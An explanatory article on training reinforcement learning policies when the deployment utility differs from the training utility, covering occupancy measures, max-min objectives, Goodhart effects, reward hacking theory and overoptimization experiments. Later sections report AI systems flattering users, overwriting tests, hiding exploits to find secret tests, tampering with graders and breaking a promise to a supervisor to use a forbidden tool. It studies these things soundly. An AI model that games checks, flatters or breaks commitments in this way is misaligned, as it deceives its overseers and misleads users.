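# Training reinforcement learning policies for a deployment utility that differs from the training utility

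## The training utility, the deployment utility and the minimax problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to make high scores more likely. The result is a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Engineers use the method to control robots and, more recently, to shape the answers of large language models.

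The training utility is the function of behaviour that training maximises. Designers build it to stand in for what they or their users want. The deployment utility is the function by which people judge the policy once it is in use. When the two differ, which researchers call utility misspecification, a policy can score well on the training utility and still do badly on the deployment utility. One response is to choose a set of utilities that might apply in deployment and train the policy to maximise its lowest score across the set. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts this idea in a general form.

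### States, actions and the occupancy measure

The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and transition probabilities, the chances of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. At each step the policy samples an action and the environment moves to a new state, and this repeats forever.

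The sum of rewards over infinitely many steps may be infinite, so the usual objective discounts future rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its original value. A larger γ gives distant rewards more weight but increases computation. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the work most algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ).

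The occupancy measure, written λ, records where a policy spends its discounted time. For each state and action,

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

A three-state example from Grand-Clément shows the calculation. From the start state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state. Every action in either of those states leads back to the start. Each visit to the good state gives a reward of 1, and the other states give 0. A policy that always chooses the action leading to the good state is in the start state on even steps, counting from 0, and in the good state on odd steps. With γ = 0.9, its discounted shares are 0.526 for the start state, 0.474 for the good state and 0 for the bad state.

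Expected reward follows directly from these shares. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of r(s, a) times the probability of being at that pair. Discounting, adding over all steps and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ r(s, a) λ(s, a),

with the right-hand sum over all pairs. That sum is the inner product of reward and occupancy: multiply matching entries and add. In the example it equals 1 × 0.474. The factor 1 − γ on the left rescales every policy's score equally and leaves their ranking alone.

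The occupancy measure also contains enough information to rebuild a policy. In each state that the policy visits, divide the share of each action by the total share of the state; Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, assign equal probabilities in states with no share at all. Some distributions over states and actions are out of reach, however, because time spent in a state has to come from starting there or arriving there:

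Σₐ λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) λ(s′, a′).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P is the transition probability, and the last sum covers all previous pairs (s′, a′). The transition probabilities thus determine which occupancy measures are possible, and a utility ranks them.

Expected reward is linear in λ, so an equal mixture of two occupancy measures has an expected reward halfway between theirs. A general utility is any function of λ, linear or not. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) considered an agent that has no reward and should visit its states as evenly as possible. They scored it by the entropy of its state visits, −Σ λ(s) log λ(s), where λ(s) is the total share of time it spends in state s. Entropy is low when a policy keeps to a few states and high when it spreads its time evenly across many.

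In the three-state example, always heading for the good state gives an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), while tossing a fair coin at the start gives 1.02, the highest possible value. No fixed reward makes the coin toss the only optimal choice, because the score is then linear in the probability of heading for the good state, so the best probability is 0 or 1, or every probability ties. Zahavy and colleagues argue more generally that every reward function has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas entropy is sometimes maximised only by policies that do. A designer who wants coverage therefore cannot always express that goal as a reward table.

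### Why the two utilities come apart

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

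OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The new reward and the user trial both drew on users' approval, so the trial was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the reward.

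The training utility can differ from the deployment utility because human judgement is biased, or because a designer scores what is easy to measure and leaves out the rest. Liu and colleagues give the example of traffic management, where the true objective may combine commute time, vehicle acceleration and the distance between vehicles, while the training utility uses average speed as a proxy for commute time.

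Modelling error is harder to notice, because designers with the right aim may still build a score that measures something else. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in them.

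Finally, users' priorities can change after training, so a utility that matched their wishes when the designers wrote it may no longer do so a year later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that AI systems may themselves influence what people want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for such change and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. A fixed list of possible utilities can allow for priorities that drift on their own, but it does not determine which preferences should count when the policy has helped to produce them.

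### Changed dynamics and wrongly learned goals

A policy can also score poorly in deployment because the environment responds differently, even if its training utility was right. Suppose the transitions in the three-state example swap, so that the action that used to lead to the good state now leads to the bad one. The same policy then spends 0.474 of its discounted time in the bad state, and its score falls from 0.474 to 0. If instead the transitions stay as they were but the people using the policy value the bad state at 1 and the good state at 0, the score also falls to 0, but the occupancy measure is the same as in training.

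Research on robust Markov decision processes has mostly studied uncertainty in the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément develops the main theory for this case and covers uncertain rewards among its extensions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) allows for both, with separate limits on how far the transition probabilities and the reward distributions may depart from their assumed values. In utility misspecification alone, the transitions are fixed and only what people value is uncertain.

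Goal misgeneralization is another failure, in which the policy keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result, with no change to the reward.

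Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found further cases in various deep learning systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can persist when training approximately maximises expected value, but not when the training objective is based on worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score. The methods it tests vary the training environments and keep the intended goal fixed.

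Scoring the deployed behaviour with the original training utility helps to tell a wrong utility from a wrongly learned goal. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns no training reward, which suggests it learned the wrong goal. A flattering chatbot can keep getting thumbs-ups, which suggests the utility itself is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can occur together, and the goblins look like an example. OpenAI applied the faulty reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that setting.

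Work in this area uses the word "utility" in different senses. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, adapted from a 2019 talk, uses it for the goal that a trained system itself pursues, as distinct from the reward used to train it. In work on general utilities, it means a standard that people apply to a policy's behaviour, regardless of what goes on inside the policy.

### The max-min formula

Let U be the uncertainty set, the collection of utilities that the designer treats as possible at deployment. The robust problem is

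**max over π of min over u ∈ U of u(λ),**

where λ is the occupancy measure of π. In words: for each policy, find the lowest score that any utility in U gives it, then choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. That lowest score is the policy's worst-case value.

The policy comes first in this formula and the utility second. Researchers often picture an adversary who looks at the finished policy and picks the utility in U that suits it least, but the formula does not assume that anyone in deployment is hostile. A policy with a worst-case value of 4 is guaranteed to score at least 4 whichever utility in U applies. The guarantee does not extend to utilities outside U. The formula does not weight utilities by their probability, and neither does the maximin rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for decisions under uncertainty.

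Liu and colleagues write the problem as a minimum over policies of a maximum over costs. Setting each utility equal to minus the cost turns this into the version above, and both are called "minimax". If U contains a single utility, the adversary has no choice and the problem reduces to ordinary training. If every utility in U is an expected reward, the problem is reward-robust reinforcement learning.

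A single decision with three options illustrates the formula. The designer trains on u1 but thinks u2 may apply in deployment.

| Option | Score under u1 (training) | Score under u2 (possible at deployment) | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With one state, the occupancy measure is the probability of choosing each option. Training on u1 alone puts all the probability on A, which scores 0 if u2 applies. Maximising the worst-case score over both utilities puts it all on C, which scores 4 under either one. Randomising cannot raise the worst-case score, because no option scores more than 4 under u2.

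The answer depends on a common scale for the two utilities. In ordinary training, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But adding 10 to u2 alone changes the worst-case values of A, B and C to 10, 7 and 4, so the formula picks A. A designer who maximizes the worst case is therefore assuming how a point under u1 compares with a point under u2.

Even on an agreed scale, choosing C over A for robustness gives up 6 points if u1 is correct. Option B would give up only 3, but the max-min rule selects C because its guaranteed minimum is one point higher.

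## How a wrong training utility makes a policy fail

Small errors in a training utility do little harm, even when every value is slightly off. Most failures come from large errors in the utility of states that training leads the policy to visit.

### When small errors are harmless

Suppose a designer trains on a proxy reward r̃ while the true reward is r, and the two differ by at most ε on every state-action pair. A policy's normalised return under the true reward, J(π) = Σ r(s, a) λ(s, a), is a weighted average of rewards whose weights add up to 1. Replacing r with r̃ therefore changes it by at most ε. Write J̃ for the return under the proxy, π̃ for the policy that maximises J̃, and π* for the policy that maximises J. Then

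J(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) − ε ≥ J̃(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps each replace one reward with the other, which changes the value by at most ε. The middle step holds because no policy beats π̃ under the proxy. Training on the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, and it can lose exactly that much. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0.8 and the proxy scores both at 0.9, then ε is 0.1 and training may pick the worse action, losing 0.2.

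The argument also holds for general utilities if the training and deployment utilities differ by at most ε on every achievable occupancy measure. If training stops δ short of the highest achievable training utility, the resulting policy's deployment utility is at most 2ε + δ below the best achievable.

Without the factor 1 − γ, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε when γ = 0.99. For a task that gives a reward at every step, returns grow by the same factor, so the bound is no larger relative to the return. When rewards are rare, a small error can make the bound as large as the whole return. At γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 adds at most 0.01 to the normalised return, and the bound allows a policy to lose all of it if the error is 0.005 on every step.

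A more exact version of the bound shows where errors count. With λ* and λ̃ for the occupancy measures of π* and π̃,

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ Σ (r − r̃) λ* + Σ (r̃ − r) λ̃.

The first sum is how much the proxy undervalues the best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the trained policy. Errors on pairs that neither policy visits contribute nothing to either sum. The same inequality holds with the starting policy in place of π* if training has raised the proxy score. In that case, if the proxy is accurate on the starting policy's behaviour, the trained policy can be worse than the starting policy only if it visits pairs that the proxy overvalues.

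Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a comment on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth argued that the standard examples are failures of generalisation and have little to do with approximation. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes may have been a fair measure of progress before the farms existed, but it was no use afterwards.

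### Attributes that the utility leaves out

Leaving something out of the training utility can cause a large error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose training utility includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but a shared resource limit prevents all the attributes from rising at once. The robot increases its training utility as far as the limit allows.

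One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers train only on revenue and engagement quality because these are easier to measure than community well-being.

Suppose the two measured attributes, revenue and engagement quality, start at 2 each, the other two, diversity and well-being, start at 6 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. At first the system can raise revenue and engagement quality without reducing the other two. It raises them to 3.7 each, and the true utility rises from 16 to 19.5. After that, it can raise them further only by reducing diversity and well-being. The true utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1,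 when each measured attribute equals 7.1 and the others equal 0. The training utility rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

In this example the floor of 0 limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true utility can fall below any chosen level under two conditions:

- For every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
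- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough before it reaches its floor.

The result holds for every continuous training utility that increases in the attributes it includes, and for every algorithm that optimises it fully. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resource spent on it adds less utility, and the gain tends to zero. The condition fails if two attributes always trade one for one in both value and resource use, since neglecting one then loses no utility.

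The training utility in this model may be entirely right about the attributes it includes, and all of the harm comes from the robot diverting resources away from the omitted attributes. If the robot could also waste resources, it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's max-min choice in that case is to switch the robot off immediately. To get a more useful answer, they assume that the robot gives nothing up without a gain, and they let the person revise the training utility as the world changes.

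### Why true reward can rise and then fall

A policy's time is also a limited resource, since the entries of its occupancy measure add up to 1. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the blog post, uses this limit to explain why the true reward often rises early in training and falls later.

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase on the polytope. The angle between two reward functions' directions measures how much they disagree, and if it is zero, they rank all policies identically.

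For example, suppose a policy makes a single choice among options A, B and C. Their proxy rewards are 10, 9 and 0, and their true rewards are 2, 10 and 0. The angle between the two reward vectors is about 54°. Training starts with equal probabilities and shifts them in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward fastest.

| Stage | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
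|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.33 | 4.00 |
| Boundary | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 9.53 | 5.79 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

Until the policy reaches the boundary, training mostly moves probability away from C, the worst option under both rewards. This first stretch always raises the true reward as long as the angle is below 90° and the policy starts inside the polytope. At the boundary, C's probability is zero, so training can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from B to A, which raises the proxy by 0.47 and lowers the true reward by 3.79.

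Larger problems have many faces, and the path changes direction each time it reaches a new one. The true reward may or may not fall after a turn. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking along the path. Later steps therefore point less and less in the proxy's direction, so they are more likely to lower a true reward whose direction is close to the proxy's.

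This suggests a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step can lower some reward in that range if its angle to the proxy exceeds 90° − θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector).

In the example, the step from the boundary makes an angle of 85° with the proxy, so the rule stops at the boundary for any θ above about 5°, with a true reward of 5.79. If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point has the highest worst-case value of any policy on the path, where the worst case is over all rewards of a fixed size within an angle θ of the proxy. So the rule is a simple case of max-min training, with a cone of rewards as the uncertainty set.

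Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, using proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, and it counts even small drops, so it does not estimate how often practical systems fail. Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is no longer guaranteed to prevent drops if the true angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the assumed bound θ.

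The discussion under *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also raised the problem that the angle weights all state-action pairs equally, whereas people usually judge a proxy on behaviour they have already seen. One of the researchers acknowledged that two rewards can seem close on that behaviour and still be far apart in angle. Another commenter imagined training an agent to move right in a Mario game. Early progress would also increase a reward for falling into pits, so a rule that protected against that reward would have to stop before the first pit. A small enough θ excludes such a reward, but the designer needs a way to know that θ is small. A third commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models follows anything like steepest ascent through occupancy measures.

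### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer would not need to stop training early if they could find a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy exists. The paper defines two rewards as hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and as unhackable otherwise.

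Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on which policies are available. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward.

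Even the first proxy is hackable if policies can make random choices. A policy that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, although the kitchen policy has the higher true reward.

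Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the available policies include all small variations around some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every available policy identically or one of them gives every available policy the same score. This is because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and when two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds for policies that nearly maximise the proxy and for nearly deterministic policies, because small variations remain possible. Unhackable pairs that meet neither condition are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite.

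The theorem makes no assumption about the size of the disagreement, so even a proxy within ε of the true reward is almost always hackable. Optimising that proxy fully, however, gives a true reward at most 2ε below the optimum. The definition of hackability also counts cases that are unlikely to arise in training, such as a complicated policy with a low proxy score and a high true score. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by contrast, counts a policy as hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a reference policy.

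### Rare, extreme errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied proxies whose errors are occasionally enormous. Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers and then use its score as the proxy reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence,

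KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P gives the new policy's probabilities and Q the reference policy's. The hope is that a policy close to the reference policy stays where the reward model is accurate.

The proxy score is V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

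Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ under the reference policy. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A new policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises the average error by 15, and its KL divergence is only about 0.02. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also raises the average by 15, but its divergence is only 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL penalty. If the true utility V is light-tailed, it barely rises, because the policy hardly ever departs from the reference policy's behaviour.

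When errors are light-tailed, a policy can't raise its average error much without a large divergence. If the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, producing errors above 10,000 once in a thousand answers raises the average error by 10 but requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

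Optimizing a proxy can fail when the size of its errors depends on the true utility, even if those errors average to zero at every level of true utility. Suppose the proxy is noisy only for mediocre answers. Selecting for very high proxy scores then picks mediocre answers that scored too high by chance, and the true utility stops improving.

Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found none that would defeat the penalty. Using the best input from the search in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Even where a policy could defeat the penalty, training may not produce that policy.

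### Experiments from 2022

Two studies from 2022 measured the gap between proxy and true reward directly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored them with the true reward. They sorted the faults into three kinds, which traffic control illustrates:

- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right quantities, such as commute time and acceleration, but gives them the wrong weights.
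- Wrong ontology: the proxy captures a concept through a different quantity, as in the earlier example of average speed.
- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as one stretch of road.

The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. In four cases, the agents' behaviour shifted suddenly as they became more capable. A proxy that works for a weak agent may therefore fail for a stronger one, and the earlier trend may give little warning.

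Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings are expensive. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised language-model policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They optimised with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

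With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)
- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, which is 37% of the distance at which its gain returns to zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), or 50% of the distance at which its gain returns to zero.

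Reinforcement learning required more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation under the two methods. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline in gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies, and their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence.

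In this experiment, the two utilities differ because the reward model makes errors when it learns from limited data. The gold model supplied the labels, so the curves don't include errors in human judgement. The curves also seem to conflict with the theorem about light-tailed errors, which predicts no decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true utility are dependent, so answers that earn undeserved proxy reward may also tend to be worse.

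*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's comparisons of answers as the true score, which still declined under these methods.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Developers often train more recent models on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but the program can have gaps of its own. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes coding models that overwrite tests, delete assertions or replace the scoring function. In terms of the 2ε bound, the proxy's error is small for honest solutions but very large once the test file has changed, and training can lead the policy to change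 it.

The same paper found a subtler case in reasoning tasks that require a general rule covering a set of examples. Models trained on verifiable rewards exploited the verifier's assumptions about what counts as correct and passed without doing the intended reasoning.

Outside evaluators have seen similar behaviour in widely used models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists 2025 reports by the evaluator METR on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by Palisade Research on o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 in a chess task. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model on that test setup.

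Choosing a reward by its results may not close such gaps. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), researchers searched over twelve parameters of a reward that gives an agent internal needs, and kept the version that best served the intended task. They then retrained the agent with a new action that reset its needs without penalty. Learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. The researchers' earlier work had found agents pressing a similar reset even though solving the task was optimal under their reward. The 2ε bound is of little use in that situation because δ, the distance from the best proxy score, may be large.

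Training can also strengthen behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small table-based policy on a reward for action quality, and varied the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait while keeping the reward function fixed. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A designer who checks only what the reward measures could miss such a change.

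One trait that may spread in this way is attention to the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. They call this reward-seeking, which means that the model acts on what it expects the grader to reward, even against the wishes of users or developers.

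Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because reward-seeking and well-intentioned models then behave alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader favoured a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows whose preference has more influence. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership, and it mostly identified which of the three each model was trained to please.

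They then tested four checkpoints saved at successive stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more, while the balance between the other parties changed less. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

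| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. A developer who tested only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved the model.

Training that rewards cheating seems to make models shift further towards the style their grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to tamper with the tests. On short Python tasks, the tampering version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the tampering version and 2 for the original.

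The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also be accidentally biased towards one party, although that would not explain a change between checkpoints given the same documents. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be difficult to train away. The usual remedy is to add situations where a proxy and the true objective diverge, but a model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in those too.

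## Choosing the set of utilities to protect against

A policy's max-min guarantee covers only the utilities in the uncertainty set, so the policy can score very badly if the set leaves out the utility that applies in deployment. If the set is too broad, every policy has a terrible worst case, which leaves little basis for choosing between policies during training. Designers therefore need evidence about what people value, and different kinds of evidence lead to different sets.

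| Set | Evidence it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around the training utility | A limit on the overall error | Large errors in a few states |
| Separate bounds for each state and action | A limit on each error | Links between errors, which makes it too cautious |
| Unknown weights on known features | A complete list of what matters | Anything not on the list |
| Utilities consistent with comparisons | Reliable judgements between outcomes | Biases that the judges share |
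| Posterior over true rewards | A hand-written reward, its intended environment and a model of the designer | Rewards outside the prior, and mistakes the model does not allow for |

### Bounds on the error

The simplest set is a ball, which contains every reward within a distance ε of the training reward r. If the distance is the largest error on any state-action pair, the ball has no effect on training. The worst reward in it is r − ε everywhere, so every policy loses exactly ε and the ranking of policies stays the same.

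Bounds affect which policy is best only when they differ between state-action pairs. If the reward may be wrong by up to ε(s, a), a policy's worst-case value is J(π) − Σ ε(s, a) λ(s, a), so training on this value discourages visits to pairs with large possible errors. A designer could set low bounds for situations that people have checked and high bounds elsewhere, but this requires knowing where the reward is unreliable. For the coding models that overwrote their tests, the designer would have needed a high bound on states where the test file had changed.

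Other balls limit the total error, for example by bounding the square root of the sum of squared errors. The adversary then puts most of the error where the policy spends most of its time, which penalizes concentrated behaviour.

Separate bounds on each state's utility, which researchers call rectangular, ignore any connection between errors in different states. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a courtyard and a car park, and residents object to noise in one of them, but the designer doesn't know which. Time is worth 0 in the place they object to and 1 in the other, so a route that spends equal time in both is worth 0.5 either way. A road around them is worth 0.4. Separate bounds would also allow both places to be worth 0, so a policy trained for the worst case would take the road, even though the route through both places is worth more whichever one residents object to.

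A set containing only these two rewards links the errors at the two places, and the max-min choice is the route through both. If each place's value is instead bounded separately between 0 and 1, the worst case is 0 at both, so the robot takes the road to guard against a reward that the designer had already ruled out. Separate bounds are easier to compute with, however, because the worst reward is the lowest one allowed at each state-action pair, whatever the policy. Ordinary training on those lowest rewards therefore solves the problem.

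### Unknown weights on known features

Designers often know which features matter but not how much each one matters. They can write the utility as a weighted sum of features, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, and let the weights vary. This couples errors automatically, because changing one weight changes the reward everywhere the feature appears. If the designer knows only that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the adversary puts all the weight on the feature with the lowest score, so the features need comparable scales.

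Varying the weights does not protect an attribute that is missing from the list. In the content recommender from the previous section, the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. Suppose the designers list only revenue and engagement quality and are unsure of their weights. Max-min training raises the lower of the two until both equal 7.1, while diversity and well-being fall to 0. Training on the plain sum of revenue and engagement quality ended at the same point, with a true utility of 14.1.

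If the designers list all four attributes, max-min training raises the lowest of the four until each equals 5. The true utility is then 20, the highest possible, even though the designers never learned the weights. In this example, a complete list matters far more than accurate weights.

### Utilities consistent with recorded comparisons

People may find it easier to compare two outcomes than to state weights. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015) proposed preference-robust optimisation, which keeps every utility function that agrees with a person's recorded choices and maximises the worst case over them. In reinforcement learning, a preference for occupancy measure λ over λ′ removes every utility with u(λ) < u(λ′). If the utility is a weighted sum of features, each answer removes the possible weights on one side of a hyperplane.

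Doubling a utility or subtracting 100 from it leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons alone don't determine a utility's scale. Without a further condition, the worst case could be arbitrarily low. The designer can prevent this by giving one outcome a score of 0 and another a score of 1 under every utility in the set.

Designers can choose questions whose answers quickly shrink the set of utilities. But if they remove every utility that disagrees with any answer, a single mistaken answer can remove the correct one. Keeping utilities that disagree with only a few answers reduces this risk but makes the set larger. It does not help when the judges share a bias. If most judges prefer flattery, more comparisons will shrink the set around a utility that rewards flattery.

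### Inferring the set from a hand-written reward

A designer's reward is also evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The reward may be wrong about anything that does not arise there.

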